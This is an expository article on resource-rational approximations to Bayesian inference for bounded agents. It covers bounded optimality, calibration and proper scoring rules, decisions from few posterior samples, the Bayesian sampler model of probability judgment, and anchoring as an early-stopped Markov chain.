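# Resource-rational approximations to Bayesian inference: which methods bounded AI agents should use, and whether their stated probabilities are calibrated

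## Exact Bayes, limited computation, and two tests for an approximation

Bayesian inference is a method of revising probabilities when new evidence arrives. A reasoner starts with a probability for each hypothesis (the prior), works out how likely the evidence would be if each hypothesis were true (the likelihood), and combines the two into a revised probability (the posterior). Many statisticians, psychologists and AI researchers treat this method as the standard for reasoning under uncertainty, but exact calculation is rarely feasible on problems of realistic size, so people, statistical software and AI systems have to approximate. Resource-rational analysis is a proposal to choose the approximation that best balances its benefits against the computation it requires. The idea began in AI research in the 1980s, and cognitive psychologists later gave it its present name.

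### Bayes' rule and what it costs

For a hypothesis $h$ and data $d$, Bayes' rule is

$$P(h\mid d)=\frac{P(h)\,P(d\mid h)}{\sum_{h'}P(h')\,P(d\mid h')}.$$

The numerator is the prior of one hypothesis times its likelihood. The denominator is the sum of this product over all hypotheses, so the posterior probabilities sum to 1.

Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives an example with two hypotheses. A disease affects 0.1% of the population, and a test comes up positive ten times as often in people who have the disease as in people who don't. A positive result multiplies the prior odds of 1 to 999 by ten, giving 10 to 999. The posterior probability of disease is therefore about 1%, so the patient is still very probably healthy.

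With two hypotheses this takes a few seconds on paper. *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) points out that the work grows in proportion to the number of hypotheses, and that number grows much faster than the size of the problem. There are over 3 million possible causal structures for six variables, and a faster computer can handle only one or two more variables. There are over 100,000 ways to sort just 10 objects into groups. When the hypotheses are continuous quantities, the sum in the denominator becomes an integral, often one that nobody can calculate directly.

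Four kinds of approximation matter here. Sampling methods draw a limited number of hypotheses, at least roughly in proportion to their posterior probabilities, and use the draws to represent the posterior. Variational methods choose a simple family of distributions, such as bell curves, and look for the member closest to the posterior. Amortized inference trains a neural network in advance to map data straight to an approximate posterior. *Black-box Bayesian inference for economic agent-based models* (2022) notes that answering a new query then requires no further simulation. A language model can also reason towards a probability in words or in code. *Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive* (2025) observes that transformers, the networks behind most language models, by default apply a fixed amount of computation to every input. A longer chain of reasoning is therefore one way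 to apply more computation to a hard question.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) responds to the objection that Bayesian updating is intractable by arguing that approximate updating is still better than having no Bayesian model of uncertainty at all. That seems right, but it is a weak standard that doesn't help a designer choose an approximation. Each family of methods also has settings that affect how it behaves. For example, a particle filter, a sampling method for sequential data, behaves very differently with one particle than with a million.

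### Choosing a method by what it costs

Resource-rational analysis turns the choice into an optimization problem. In slightly simplified notation, the best procedure is

$$h^{*}=\arg\max_{h\in H}\Big(\mathbb{E}[u(\text{result})\mid h]-\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}\mid h]\Big).$$

Here $h$ is a procedure rather than a hypothesis, and $H$ is the set of procedures that a given machine or brain can run. The utility $u$ is the utility of the procedure's result, which may be a decision, a judgment or an updated belief. The cost term is the value of what the agent could otherwise have done with the time and resources the procedure uses. Lieder's *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality* also gives a version that is easier to apply, in which the agent maximizes expected reward minus the product of expected running time and the value of a unit of time.

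Horvitz had already set out the core of this idea in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), while working on medical decision systems at Stanford. He split the net value of running an inference procedure into two parts. The object-related value is the benefit of knowing more about the problem, such as which treatment would help. The inference-related value is the loss from the computing itself, chiefly the harm from delay.

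Horvitz's example is an automated system in an intensive-care unit. The system must estimate the probability that a patient with rapidly changing respiratory symptoms has a certain condition before it decides on a costly treatment. It can run a random simulation, whose estimate keeps getting more precise, or a cruder method, which omits less important dependencies from the model and improves quickly at first, then more slowly. A physician has specified beforehand how fast an answer loses value as the patient waits. With this discount for delay, the net value of each method rises to a peak and then falls. At first, the simulation has the higher peak. When the patient begins to show signs of poor oxygenation, answers lose value faster, and the cruder method has the higher peak. Horvitz adds that under severe enough time pressure, a stored default policy may be worth more than any computed result.

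The medical model and the two algorithms stay the same, so only how much delay matters changes the answer. However, Horvitz drew the curves to illustrate the reasoning and did not measure them. The example also assumes that the system already has accurate information about how quickly each method improves on this kind of problem, which may be the hardest thing for a designer to find out.

There is a further difficulty, which is that deciding how long to think also takes time. Horvitz accepted that designers would have to cap this second layer of deliberation by rule of thumb, or face an infinite regress. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, instead moved the optimization from the agent to its designer. Their definition compares whole programs:

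$$l_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M}V(l,M,\mathbf{E}),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs that machine $M$ can run and $V$ is the expected utility of running program $l$ across the environments $\mathbf{E}$. They call an agent with such a program bounded-optimal. Any time that a program spends deliberating already counts in its score, so the agent never has to solve the optimization itself. Some program always meets this standard, which is also the usual reply to proofs that good approximation is hard.

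Russell and Subramanian use three decision procedures to show how timing affects which one is best. The first has quality 0.2 and takes 2 seconds, the second has quality 0.5 and takes 5 seconds, and the third has quality 0.7 and takes 7 seconds. If the deadline is known to be 8 seconds, the third is best. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any point in the next 10 seconds, the third procedure, run alone, has a 30% chance of finishing in time and an average value of 0.21, while the second has a 50% chance and an average value of 0.25. The comparison is simple because the example supplies every quality and running time. For chess on a personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory, there are about 2 to the power of 67 million candidate programs, and Russell and Subramanian say they cannot yet identify the best one.

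Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman (2015), in *Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*, brought the approach to human psychology under the name resource-rational analysis. They start from a set of elementary operations, for instance drawing one sample from the posterior, and give each operation a cost. The best sequence of operations is then the one with the highest value of computation, which they define as

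$$\text{VOC}(c)=\mathbb{E}_{B}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[Q(s,a)\mid B]\Big]-\text{cost}(c).$$

$B$ is the agent's belief after computation $c$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the long-run reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$. A better belief increases the first term of the formula only by leading to a better choice of action. A computation that could never change which action looks best therefore adds nothing to that term, however much it improves the belief.

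Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, set the method out in five steps:

1. Describe the problem that the mind is solving, along with its ideal solution.
2. Propose a class of algorithms that could approximate the solution, what their resources cost, and how much extra accuracy is worth.
3. Find the algorithm in the class that strikes the best balance between accuracy and resources.
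4. Test the predictions of that algorithm against data.
5. Where the predictions fail, revise the description of the problem or the assumed architecture and go round again, stopping once the assumptions are realistic enough.

Lieder, Callaway and Griffiths have since written a book on the approach, *The Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* (2026). According to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), recent proposals in AI safety use the approach because the people with whom an AI system should be aligned have limited cognitive abilities.

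The five steps are meant to explain a mind that already exists. If a psychologist guesses wrong in step 2 about the resources a computation uses, the error shows up in step 4 as a mismatch with how people behave. A designer has no such behavior to match, so step 4 becomes a performance test of the system as built, and the designer has to decide how much accuracy is worth. Lieder and Griffiths present resource rationality as a methodological device and not as a new standard for judging people, although Lieder's précis does call it a normative standard. Choosing algorithms for machines requires the normative reading. This use has a precedent, since Russell and Subramanian originally developed bounded optimality for designing artificial agents.

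### Measuring a stated probability

A stated probability is a number that an agent reports for an event, as distinct from whatever inside the agent drives its choices. Such a number can be right or wrong in several ways.

Suppose it rains on 60 of 200 days. One forecaster says 30% every day. A second says 90% on 50 days, 45 of which have rain, and 10% on the other 150, 15 of which have rain. Both are calibrated, because it rains on a fraction $x$ of the days to which either forecaster gives probability $x$. Only the second is much help to someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, because her forecasts are sharper. Sharpness is how far stated probabilities depart from the base rate, which is 30% here. Her probabilities depart from it by 60 percentage points on 50 days and by 20 on the rest, while the first forecaster always states the base rate.

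The Brier score rewards both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0, so lower is better. The forecaster who always says 30% scores 0.21, and the sharper one scores 0.09.

The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule: a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating the probability she believes. If she believes 70%, her expected penalty is 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%. Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. If she were paid in proportion to the probability she gave to the actual outcome, she would earn 0.58 on average by saying 70% and 0.70 by saying 100%. Another proper rule is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual outcome. Its penalty is infinite when she gives probability zero to something that then occurs.

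KL divergence is closely related to the log score. It measures how far a distribution $q$ is from a distribution $p$:

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The most useful interpretation here is Neyman's, in which the divergence is the expected loss in log score when an agent states $q$ and $p$ is correct. If the true chance of an event is 50% and the agent states 90%, the divergence is 0.51. If the true chance is 90% and the agent states 50%, it is 0.37. Because the measure is not symmetric, an approximation that minimizes it in one direction can differ from one that minimizes it in the other.

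A set of stated probabilities is coherent if it obeys the axioms of probability. An agent that gives 70% to rain and 40% to no rain is incoherent, since the two should sum to 100%. A bookmaker could sell it two bets at those prices, one paying \$1 if it rains and the other paying \$1 if it doesn't. The bookmaker would collect \$1.10 and pay out \$1 whatever the weather, which is called a Dutch book. Coherence is a fairly weak requirement, though. An agent that says 99% for rain and 1% for no rain every day is coherent, but its forecasts are terrible in a place where it rains on 30% of days.

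### When exact posteriors are calibrated

An agent that computes exact posteriors gets calibration for free under one condition: the truth really is a draw from the agent's prior, and the data really do come from the agent's model. The argument, which Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate posterior recalibration*, go through, is short. Let $\theta$ be the unknown truth and $y$ the data. Nature draws $\theta$ from $p(\theta)$ and then $y$ from $p(y\mid\theta)$. The probability of the pair factors in two ways:

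$$p(\theta)\,p(y\mid\theta)=p(y)\,p(\theta\mid y).$$

The right-hand side describes drawing the data first and then drawing the truth from the posterior. So among all cases with the same data, an event with posterior probability $x$ happens a fraction $x$ of the time. The fraction is still $x$ when we pool all the data sets that lead the agent to state a probability of $x$.

We can check this with the disease test. If the test comes up positive for 90% of ill people and 9% of healthy ones, the ratio is still ten. In a population of a million where 1,000 people are ill, 900 of them test positive, along with 89,910 healthy people. The ill make up 0.99% of the positives, which is the posterior that Bayes' rule gives.

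Suppose the agent uses the same test and the same 0.1% prior at a clinic where 5% of patients are ill. Out of a million patients, 45,000 ill people and 85,500 healthy people test positive, so about 34% of those who test positive have the disease. The agent still puts the probability at 1%, even though its arithmetic is correct, because its prior is too low for this clinic.

A wrong model is just as damaging. Neyman imagines a patient who takes several tests whose errors may be related. If the results are treated as independent evidence, two positives raise the probability to about 9%. But if the second test always gives the same result as the first, it adds no information, and the probability should stay at 1%. More computation helps with neither problem, so weighing accuracy against computing time won't fix them. On one simulation problem in *Amortized Probabilistic Conditioning for Optimization,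 Simulation and Inference* (2024), a trained network's average deviation from perfect calibration was 0.10 without the correct prior and 0.03 with it.

Approximation can spoil calibration even when the prior and the model are both right. Cai and colleagues write that intervals from approximate posteriors can be too narrow and do not in general contain the truth as often as they should. In a simple test, they took a model whose exact posterior is a known bell curve and shrank the curve's standard deviation to a third of its correct value, so that a nominal 95% interval contains the truth only about 49% of the time. They then simulated many truths and data sets from the model, checked where each truth fell within its approximate posterior, and calculated how much the posteriors needed to be widened to correct their coverage. One of their two methods gave a factor of 3.08, close to the correct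 3, and the widened 95% intervals contained the truth 95.1% of the time. The correction did not require knowing the exact posterior, but it did require the model to be true, because all the test cases were simulated from it.

The first part of that procedure is a standard diagnostic called simulation-based calibration. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) explains that exact posteriors, averaged over data simulated from the model, return the prior, so any discrepancy means that something in the analysis has gone wrong. The absence of a discrepancy is weaker evidence, because a method that ignored the data and returned the prior, much like the forecaster who says 30% every day, would also pass. *Benchmarking Simulation-Based Inference* (2021) points out this problem and calls it a realistic failure in practice.

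The guarantee also holds only on average. According to *Bayesian Workflow* (2020), Bayesian inference is generally calibrated over the whole prior, but not for any single value of the unknown quantity. An agent could be overconfident for some values and underconfident for others and still look calibrated overall. This is not very reassuring for someone who has already collected the data. In *Posterior SBC*, Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) propose a version of the check that tests whether the inference works given the data actually observed.

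### Two questions for any approximation

The first test of an approximation is whether it offers the best trade-off between accuracy and computation. The result depends on which procedures the designer compares and how they weigh computation against accuracy. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) notes that resource-rational analysis leaves considerable freedom in choosing mechanisms, representations and penalties for using resources. In some problems, the same method may win under any sensible set of choices, and the analysis then supports a clear recommendation. In others, a modest change in the penalty for delay may reverse the ranking, much as it did in Horvitz's intensive-care unit, and the recommendation is then only as good as the estimate of that penalty.

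The second test is whether an agent can report the resulting probability to someone who will take it at face value. The resource-rational formula doesn't guarantee this. Suppose that treatment is worthwhile whenever the probability of disease exceeds 5%, and that the exact posterior for some patient is 60%. A quick method that returns 6% leads to the same treatment as a slow method that returns 60%. If the same holds across patients, the quick method is the resource-rational choice, and it is the right one if only treatment matters. But a patient who asks about her chances will be told a probability ten times too low. The designer could instead define the utility as a proper score of the stated probability. A more accurate probability would then increase utility, which might well justify the slower method's extra computation.

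## Deciding from one or a few samples of the posterior

The simplest sampling agent draws one hypothesis from its posterior, treats it as true, and acts. For example, a driver choosing between a bridge and a tunnel would imagine one plausible state of the traffic and take whichever route is faster in it. Statisticians usually want far more draws. Vul and colleagues cite textbook advice that 100 are often enough, but that 2,500 or more may be necessary when rare events matter. They conclude that if the aim is to act well rather than to describe the posterior, often only one draw is worth the time.

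### Evidence that people decide from few samples

The question arose because, in many experiments, the average answer across people matches a Bayesian model closely, but individual answers don't. For example, Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked people to predict everyday quantities, such as the total baking time of a cake that has already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median prediction was close to the median of the correct posterior, but individual predictions were spread about as widely as the posterior itself, as if each person had thought of one or a few cakes. If everyone had known the posterior and given the best single guess, their predictions would have been roughly the same.

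Goodman and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalyzed the answers of more than 100 people who had learned to sort objects into two categories. The proportion of people who put a new object in the first category matched the predictions of a Bayesian model that averages over all possible sorting rules. But the model did poorly at predicting each individual's answers across seven test objects. Those answers were more consistent with each person picking one or a few rules, with probability proportional to the posterior, and applying them to all seven objects.

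Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008) saw such results as a challenge to the Bayesian account. They showed that two samples per person could explain the prediction data, and argued that a theory with so few samples is a different theory from Bayesian inference. Vul and colleagues reply that a Bayesian reasoner whose thinking takes time might well choose to draw only a few samples.

If that is right, people should draw more samples when more is at stake. Vul and colleagues checked this using 25 published experiments on probability matching, in which people choose an option on about 70% of trials if it pays off 70% of the time, instead of choosing it every time. Drawing one sample per choice produces this behavior, and drawing more pushes choices towards the better option. Vul and colleagues converted the strength of people's preference for the better option into an implied number of samples, which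 rose with the stakes (correlation 0.61, 95% interval 0.28 to 0.81). But the conversion assumes that people are sampling, and anything else that makes people more careful when money is involved would produce the same correlation.

### How many samples are worth the time

The basic model has two actions, exactly one of which is correct. Let $p$ be the posterior probability that the first action is correct. An agent with the exact posterior always takes the action more likely to be correct. A sampling agent draws $k$ possible states of the world from the posterior and takes the action that is correct in most of them. An odd $k$ avoids ties.

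More samples help most when the problem is moderately hard. If $p$ is 0.5, no method does better than guessing. If $p$ is 0.99, an agent with one sample almost always chooses the right action. But if $p$ is 0.7, the exact agent is right 70% of the time, an agent with three samples about 61%, and an agent with one sample 58%.

The agent doesn't know $p$ in advance, so Vul and colleagues treat all values as equally likely. The average accuracy then has a simple formula. When $p$ is uniform between 0 and 1, the number of samples that favor the first action is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $k$. If $s$ of them favor it, the probability that it really is correct is $(s+1)/(k+2)$, a result known as Laplace's rule of succession. The agent picks whichever action has the larger of the two probabilities, and averaging that larger probability over all values of $s$ gives

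$$\text{accuracy}(k)=\frac{3}{4}-\frac{1}{4(k+2)}\qquad(k\text{ odd}).$$

A decision based on one sample is right 66.7% of the time, compared with 70% for three samples and 75% for exact inference. Random guessing is right 50% of the time, so one sample gives two-thirds of the improvement that exact inference gives over guessing.

Samples also take time. Let $r$ be the time it takes to act, divided by the time it takes to draw one sample. If a correct choice earns 1 and an error costs nothing, the agent earns reward at a rate proportional to

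$$\frac{\text{accuracy}(k)}{r+k}.$$

When errors carry no penalty, drawing one sample earns more than drawing three if $r$ is below 39. If $r$ is below 3, the agent does best to guess without sampling, because it can then make many more choices. If an error loses as much as a correct choice earns, a random guess earns nothing on average, so the agent should always draw at least one sample, and three become better than one once $r$ exceeds 9. Vul and colleagues, who calculated the best number of samples over a grid of time ratios, put the threshold for drawing any samples at 2 rather than 3 when errors carry no penalty. When errors are penalized, they recommend a single sample for ratios below 10, close to the formula's threshold of 9.

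They speculate that a ratio of about 10 is reasonable for laboratory tasks, since a trial lasts a few seconds and considering a hypothesis may take a few hundred milliseconds. At that ratio, one sample is clearly best if errors carry no penalty. If errors are penalized, three samples are better than one, but only by about 1.5%, so a designer who is unsure of the ratio loses little by choosing either.

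The choice matters more when sampling is quick relative to acting. If acting takes 100 times as long as drawing a sample, the best number of samples is five when errors carry no penalty and nine when they are penalized. An agent that still drew one sample would have a reward rate 3% below the best possible in the first case and 21% below it in the second. The case for a single sample therefore depends on the penalty for errors as well as on how long a sample takes.

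Vul and colleagues get similar results for harder choices. With up to 32 options, one sample is still best over a wide range of times per sample, although the best number reaches 75 when there are many options and samples take very little time. If the time per sample is fixed, then as options are added, the best number of samples grows with the logarithm of the number of options, and accuracy falls. People's response times follow the same logarithmic pattern (the Hick–Hyman law), which gives the model some independent support. For continuous choices, such as where to aim, extra samples are worthwhile only for targets of intermediate size, because aiming at very small targets is hopeless and missing very large ones is almost impossible.

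All these results assume that the agent draws new samples for each decision. If one set of samples can inform ten decisions, the sampling time per decision falls to a tenth. A ratio of 10 is then effectively 100, and the best number of samples when errors carry no penalty rises from one to five. Vul and colleagues expect this to matter most for abstract hypotheses, such as a rule for sorting objects, because they apply to many cases.

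### What an agent with few samples can report

Vul and colleagues limit their claim to choices. They note that people who give graded judgments, such as how likely one thing is to cause another, seem to use many more samples or the whole posterior. This makes sense because a sample that is good enough for choosing an action can still give a very poor estimate of a probability.

Suppose that the agent reports the raw frequency in its samples. With one sample, it can only ever say 0% or 100%. In the uniform model, the events to which it gives 100% happen only two-thirds of the time. Its expected Brier score is

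$$\frac{1}{6}+\frac{1}{6k}.$$

The first term is the score of the exact posterior, which is above zero because even a perfect reasoner can't predict every outcome. The second is the penalty for estimating $p$ from $k$ draws. For one sample the total is 0.333, which is worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 50%. Beating 0.25 takes at least three samples, since two only equal it.

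The remedy is to treat the samples as data about $p$ and report $(s+1)/(k+2)$ instead. An agent with one sample then says 67% or 33%, and an agent with three samples that all agree says 80%. The expected score becomes

$$\frac{1}{6}+\frac{1}{6(k+2)},$$

so the correction is worth exactly as much as two extra samples.

| Samples | Accuracy of choice | Brier score, raw frequency | Brier score, corrected |
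|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.222 |
| 3 | 0.700 | 0.222 | 0.200 |
| 5 | 0.714 | 0.200 | 0.190 |
| 9 | 0.727 | 0.185 | 0.182 |
| Exact posterior | 0.750 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

The corrected reports are also calibrated on average. Events that the agent puts at 67% after one sample happen 67% of the time. But the reports are less sharp than exact posteriors. They are always 17 percentage points from the base rate of 50%, while exact posteriors are 25 points away on average.

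This calibration depends on all values of $p$ being equally common. If every question had a posterior of 90% or 10%, a single sample would be right 82% of the time, and a report of 67% would be underconfident. If every posterior were 60% or 40%, the sample would be right only 52% of the time, and the same report would be overconfident.

The correction never changes which action has the majority, so it earns nothing if the designer rewards only choices. Suppose instead that the designer pays the agent for each report by how much its expected Brier score improves on always saying 50%. With the correction, the rate of reward is then proportional to

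$$\frac{k}{(k+2)(r+k)}.$$

For reporting at a time ratio of 10, four and five samples tie for best, and one sample earns about a third less. With the same hardware and posterior, though, one sample is best for choosing when errors carry no penalty.

### The Bayesian sampler

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, propose that people make this kind of correction when they judge probabilities. On their account, someone who wonders about the chance of hitting a coconut at a village fair remembers or imagines some throws and counts the successes. She then combines the count with a generic prior about how probable events tend to be. If $S$ of $N$ samples are successes, she reports

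$$\hat P=\frac{S+\beta}{N+2\beta}.$$

The number $\beta$ describes the prior. Setting it to 1 treats all probabilities as equally common and gives the correction above. The raw frequency corresponds to a $\beta$ of 0, which assumes that every event is either certain or impossible. Zhu and colleagues estimated a realistic value from how often phrases such as "doubtful" and "likely" occur in a large collection of British English, and which probabilities people attach to them. The best fit was 0.27, which favors probabilities near 0 and 1. With that value, an agent that draws one successful sample reports 82% instead of 67%. A designer who uses this formula therefore has to know something about the questions the agent will face.

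The model explains why people's probability judgments tend to avoid extremes. If the underlying probability is 95% and a person draws five samples with $\beta$ equal to 1, her average report is about 82%. Psychologists call this conservatism and usually treat it as a bias. Zhu and colleagues argue that it makes the reports more accurate on the whole, because a few samples can't justify a report of 0% or 100%.

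The main rival is a model by Costello and Watts in which people report raw frequencies but sometimes misremember a success as a failure or the reverse. Memory errors also pull average judgments towards 50%, and for simple events the two models can predict exactly the same averages. They differ on conditional probabilities, such as the chance that a frosty day is also icy. In an experiment where 59 people judged the probabilities of English weather, the Bayesian sampler best explained the average judgments of 40 participants, and the memory-error model those of 18. In a second experiment, the Bayesian sampler best explained those of 52 out of 84. Individual responses distinguished the models less clearly. The Bayesian sampler fitted them better when both models were limited to small samples. With larger samples this advantage disappeared, and in the second experiment the memory-error model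 fitted more people.

For someone designing an agent, the models differ much more than these comparisons suggest. With one sample and a uniform prior, the memory-error model matches the Bayesian sampler's average reports if it misreads a third of its samples. But each of its reports is still 0% or 100%, so the matching average doesn't help a person who receives only one. Its expected Brier score is 0.444, twice the Bayesian sampler's 0.222.

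Later work has extended the model and tried to measure how many samples people use. *How many instances come to mind when making probability estimates?* infers the number from how much a person's repeated judgments vary, since judgments based on fewer samples vary more. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (2023) allows successive samples to resemble each other, and covers choices, confidence and response times as well as probability judgments. *Noise in Cognition* (2025) adds that a small sample depends on where the search begins, which may explain why people's estimates stay too close to a starting value.

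### Why separate corrections make reports incoherent

Correcting each event separately can make a person's probabilities inconsistent, which Zhu and colleagues illustrate with the coconut. Suppose a person imagines one throw, in which the ball hits the coconut and knocks it off its stick. With $\beta$ equal to 1, she gives a probability of 2/3 to a hit, 2/3 to a hit that knocks the coconut off, and 1/3 to a hit that leaves it in place. The last two events are the only ways to get a hit, so their probabilities should add up to 2/3, but they add up to 1.

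A bookmaker could exploit this with bets that each pay \$1 if won. He sells her one bet on each kind of hit, for \$1 in total, and buys from her a single bet on a hit of any kind for 67 cents. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so she loses 33 cents.

The problem gets worse as the number of possibilities grows. In a ten-horse race, an agent that imagines the race once gives 2/3 to the imagined winner and 1/3 to each of the other nine horses, for a total of 367%. These probabilities can't be calibrated either, because they average 37% while only one horse in ten wins. Correcting each probability separately treats every horse as having a 50% chance before any sampling, which can't be true of all ten.

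The agent can avoid this by correcting all ten probabilities together. It adds one imaginary observation to each possible result, then reports 2/11 for the horse that won and 1/11 for each of the others, which sum to 1. Zhu and colleagues describe this kind of prior, called a Dirichlet prior, and show that it makes judgments coherent on average. They suspect that people don't use it because real events are often ambiguous, and the correct formula depends on how someone divides up the possibilities.

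They also argue that a sampling agent can't be fully coherent anyway, because it will draw different samples for different questions. People seem to remember summaries of their samples rather than the samples themselves. This argument is much weaker for software, which can store its samples. If it answers every question from the same stored set with a joint correction, its reports will be exactly coherent, though they may still be inaccurate if the set is small.

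### Sampling without represented probabilities

Sanborn and Chater (2016), in *Bayesian Brains without Probabilities*, go further and argue that a Bayesian brain need not represent or calculate probabilities at all. This would explain why people can do well at tasks that seem to require Bayesian inference, such as perception and language, but badly on simple probability questions. Chater, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic biases meet the Bayesian brain*, hope the same idea can account for many classic errors in human judgment.

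A system can follow a probability distribution without storing any probabilities. Sanborn and Chater (2017), in *The sampling brain*, illustrate this with the Boltzmann machine, an early type of neural network. Its units switch on and off at random, in a way that depends on the units they are connected to. The network settles into visiting different patterns with different frequencies, and training can make those frequencies match a distribution in the data. If someone then fixes some units to represent an observation, the remaining units visit patterns in proportion to their probability given that observation, as Bayes' rule requires. At any moment the network contains only one pattern, and no unit stores that pattern's probability.

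Sanborn and Chater contrast this with Friston's free energy theory, in which neurons encode the parameters of a simpler distribution that approximates the posterior, such as the center and width of a bell curve. An agent built that way can read out these parameters, although they may be wrong.

Whether a pure sampler has probabilistic beliefs depends partly on what we mean by a belief. *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity* identifies subjective probability with the tendency to produce particular samples. On this view, a network that would produce rain in 70% of its samples believes in rain to degree 70%, even if it never calculates that number. To report the number, the network has to run repeatedly and count the results. Estimating a 70% tendency to within 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 2,000 independent samples. Stating a probability therefore requires a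 new computation, much longer than the one behind the network's choice.

### Slow samples and rare disasters

The formulas for accuracy and Brier score assume that each sample is an independent draw from the exact posterior. Vul and colleagues acknowledge that producing one such draw may be slow. Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard family of methods that move step by step through the possible hypotheses, may need many steps before its first usable draw, and producing even one adequate sample can be intractable. The draws also tend to resemble each other. If an agent counts three copies of one sample as three independent successes, it reports 80% when only 67% is justified.

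"One sample" is therefore a poor unit for comparing the computation time of real algorithms. If a good draw takes a thousand steps, a designer has to count all of them in the time ratio. This could lower the ratio from 100 to well below 1, where guessing is optimal in the model if errors carry no penalty and taking one sample is optimal if they do. A different approximation that doesn't use sampling might do better than either, but the model doesn't include one.

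The assumption of equal stakes is more dangerous. Vul and colleagues give the example of Russian roulette, where one of six chambers contains a bullet. An agent that samples one outcome will draw an empty chamber five times out of six and conclude that pulling the trigger is safe. With three samples, it will still draw only empty chambers 58% of the time, and with ten samples, 16%. If a disaster has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the agent needs about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it even once.

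Correcting the frequencies doesn't solve this problem. If none of ten samples contains the 1-in-1,000 disaster, the corrected report with a uniform prior is 1/12, or about 8%, which is more than 80 times too high. The raw frequency is zero, which would lead the agent to ignore the danger. Either report could lead to a very bad decision about insurance or safety equipment. The agent needs a prior suited to rare events, many more samples, or a different way of drawing them. Vul and colleagues suggest sampling high-stakes outcomes more often than their probability warrants. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* develops this idea as a possible explanation of why extreme events come to mind so easily.

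## Samples biased by early stopping or by the stakes

An agent that draws a few samples from the exact posterior makes noisy choices, but the samples are right on average. A designer can sometimes do better with biased samples, either by stopping a step-by-step sampler while its starting point still influences the answer or by sampling high-stakes outcomes more often than their probability warrants. Either method can be the best use of limited computation for one decision, but it can also make the probabilities the agent reports badly wrong.

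### Stopping a Markov chain early

*The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and Goodman, 2017) models how people estimate unknown numbers, such as the boiling point of water on Mount Everest. Many people start from 100°C and adjust downwards. In the model, they adjust using the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard Markov chain method. At each step, the algorithm proposes a small random change to the current estimate. It always accepts a value that is more probable under the posterior, and accepts a less probable one with a probability equal to the new value's posterior probability divided by the old one's. After enough steps, the chain visits each value in proportion to its posterior probability, wherever it started.

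Before then, the estimate is biased towards the starting value. If the chain starts at $a$ and the posterior mean is $\mu$, the bias after $t$ steps is at most $|a-\mu|\,r^{t}$, where $r$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the problem and the size of the steps. If the bias is as large as this limit allows, the average estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat x_t]=r^{t}a+(1-r^{t})\mu.$$

Each step removes a fixed fraction of the remaining bias, so later steps achieve less, but every step takes the same time. The best number of steps minimizes the expected error plus the cost of the time:

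$$t^{*}=\arg\min_t\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,|x-\hat x_t|\,\big]+\gamma t,$$

where $x$ is the true value and $\gamma$ is the cost of one step.

For example, suppose that the starting guess is 16 units too high, each step halves the bias, and the agent loses one point per unit of bias. For simplicity, we ignore the random scatter of the estimate. The first four steps save 8, 4, 2 and 1 points. If the agent also loses 1.5 points per step, it should take three steps and accept a bias of 2. If it loses 3 points per step, it should take two and accept a bias of 4. As long as the agent loses some points for each step, removing the bias completely is not worthwhile.

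Lieder and colleagues find that, for a bell-shaped posterior and a wide range of plausible penalties for taking time, the best number of steps is far smaller than the number needed to remove the bias. The earlier *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring* (Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman, 2012) found that reasonably accurate decisions are possible long before the chain converges to the posterior.

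This gives a designer a stopping rule only if they know $r$. In the example $r$ is 0.5, but on a hard problem it may be very close to 1. Finding out often takes a lot of computation, because a chain that is stuck in one region of the posterior can look as if it has settled.

### Anchoring in people

Anchoring is a bias towards a starting value. In the original demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune. They asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was above or below the number it landed on, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. Higher numbers on the wheel led to higher estimates, even though people knew the wheel was random.

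The model explains this as a chain that starts at the wheel's number and stops early. It assumes that people fix the number of steps to suit typical problems rather than the particular anchor, so the remaining bias grows in proportion to the anchor's distance from the answer. It also implies that people should anchor more when they are uncertain, because when many values are about equally plausible, the chain accepts steps away from the answer almost as often as steps toward it.

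In a set of 15 estimation questions by Jacowitz and Kahneman, the estimates of people given a low anchor and people given a high one differed by about 48% of the distance between the anchors. In the fitted model, the figure is 53%. But Lieder and colleagues inferred the time penalties from the estimates instead of measuring them, and some of the inferred values are hard to believe. In one experiment, people adjusted less while trying to remember eight letters. To reproduce this, the model must use 60 steps without the memory task and 14 with it, and the penalty for a step relative to the penalty for error has to rise about 1,500-fold.

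A better test sets the penalties for time and error directly. In *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and colleagues, 2018), people used a timetable and ten past departures to predict when a commuter would get on a bus. Each prediction was worth up to 100 points. Depending on the condition, participants lost 0 or 30 points per second of thinking and 0 or 10 points per unit of error. The analysis covered 24 people, who each did all four combinations.

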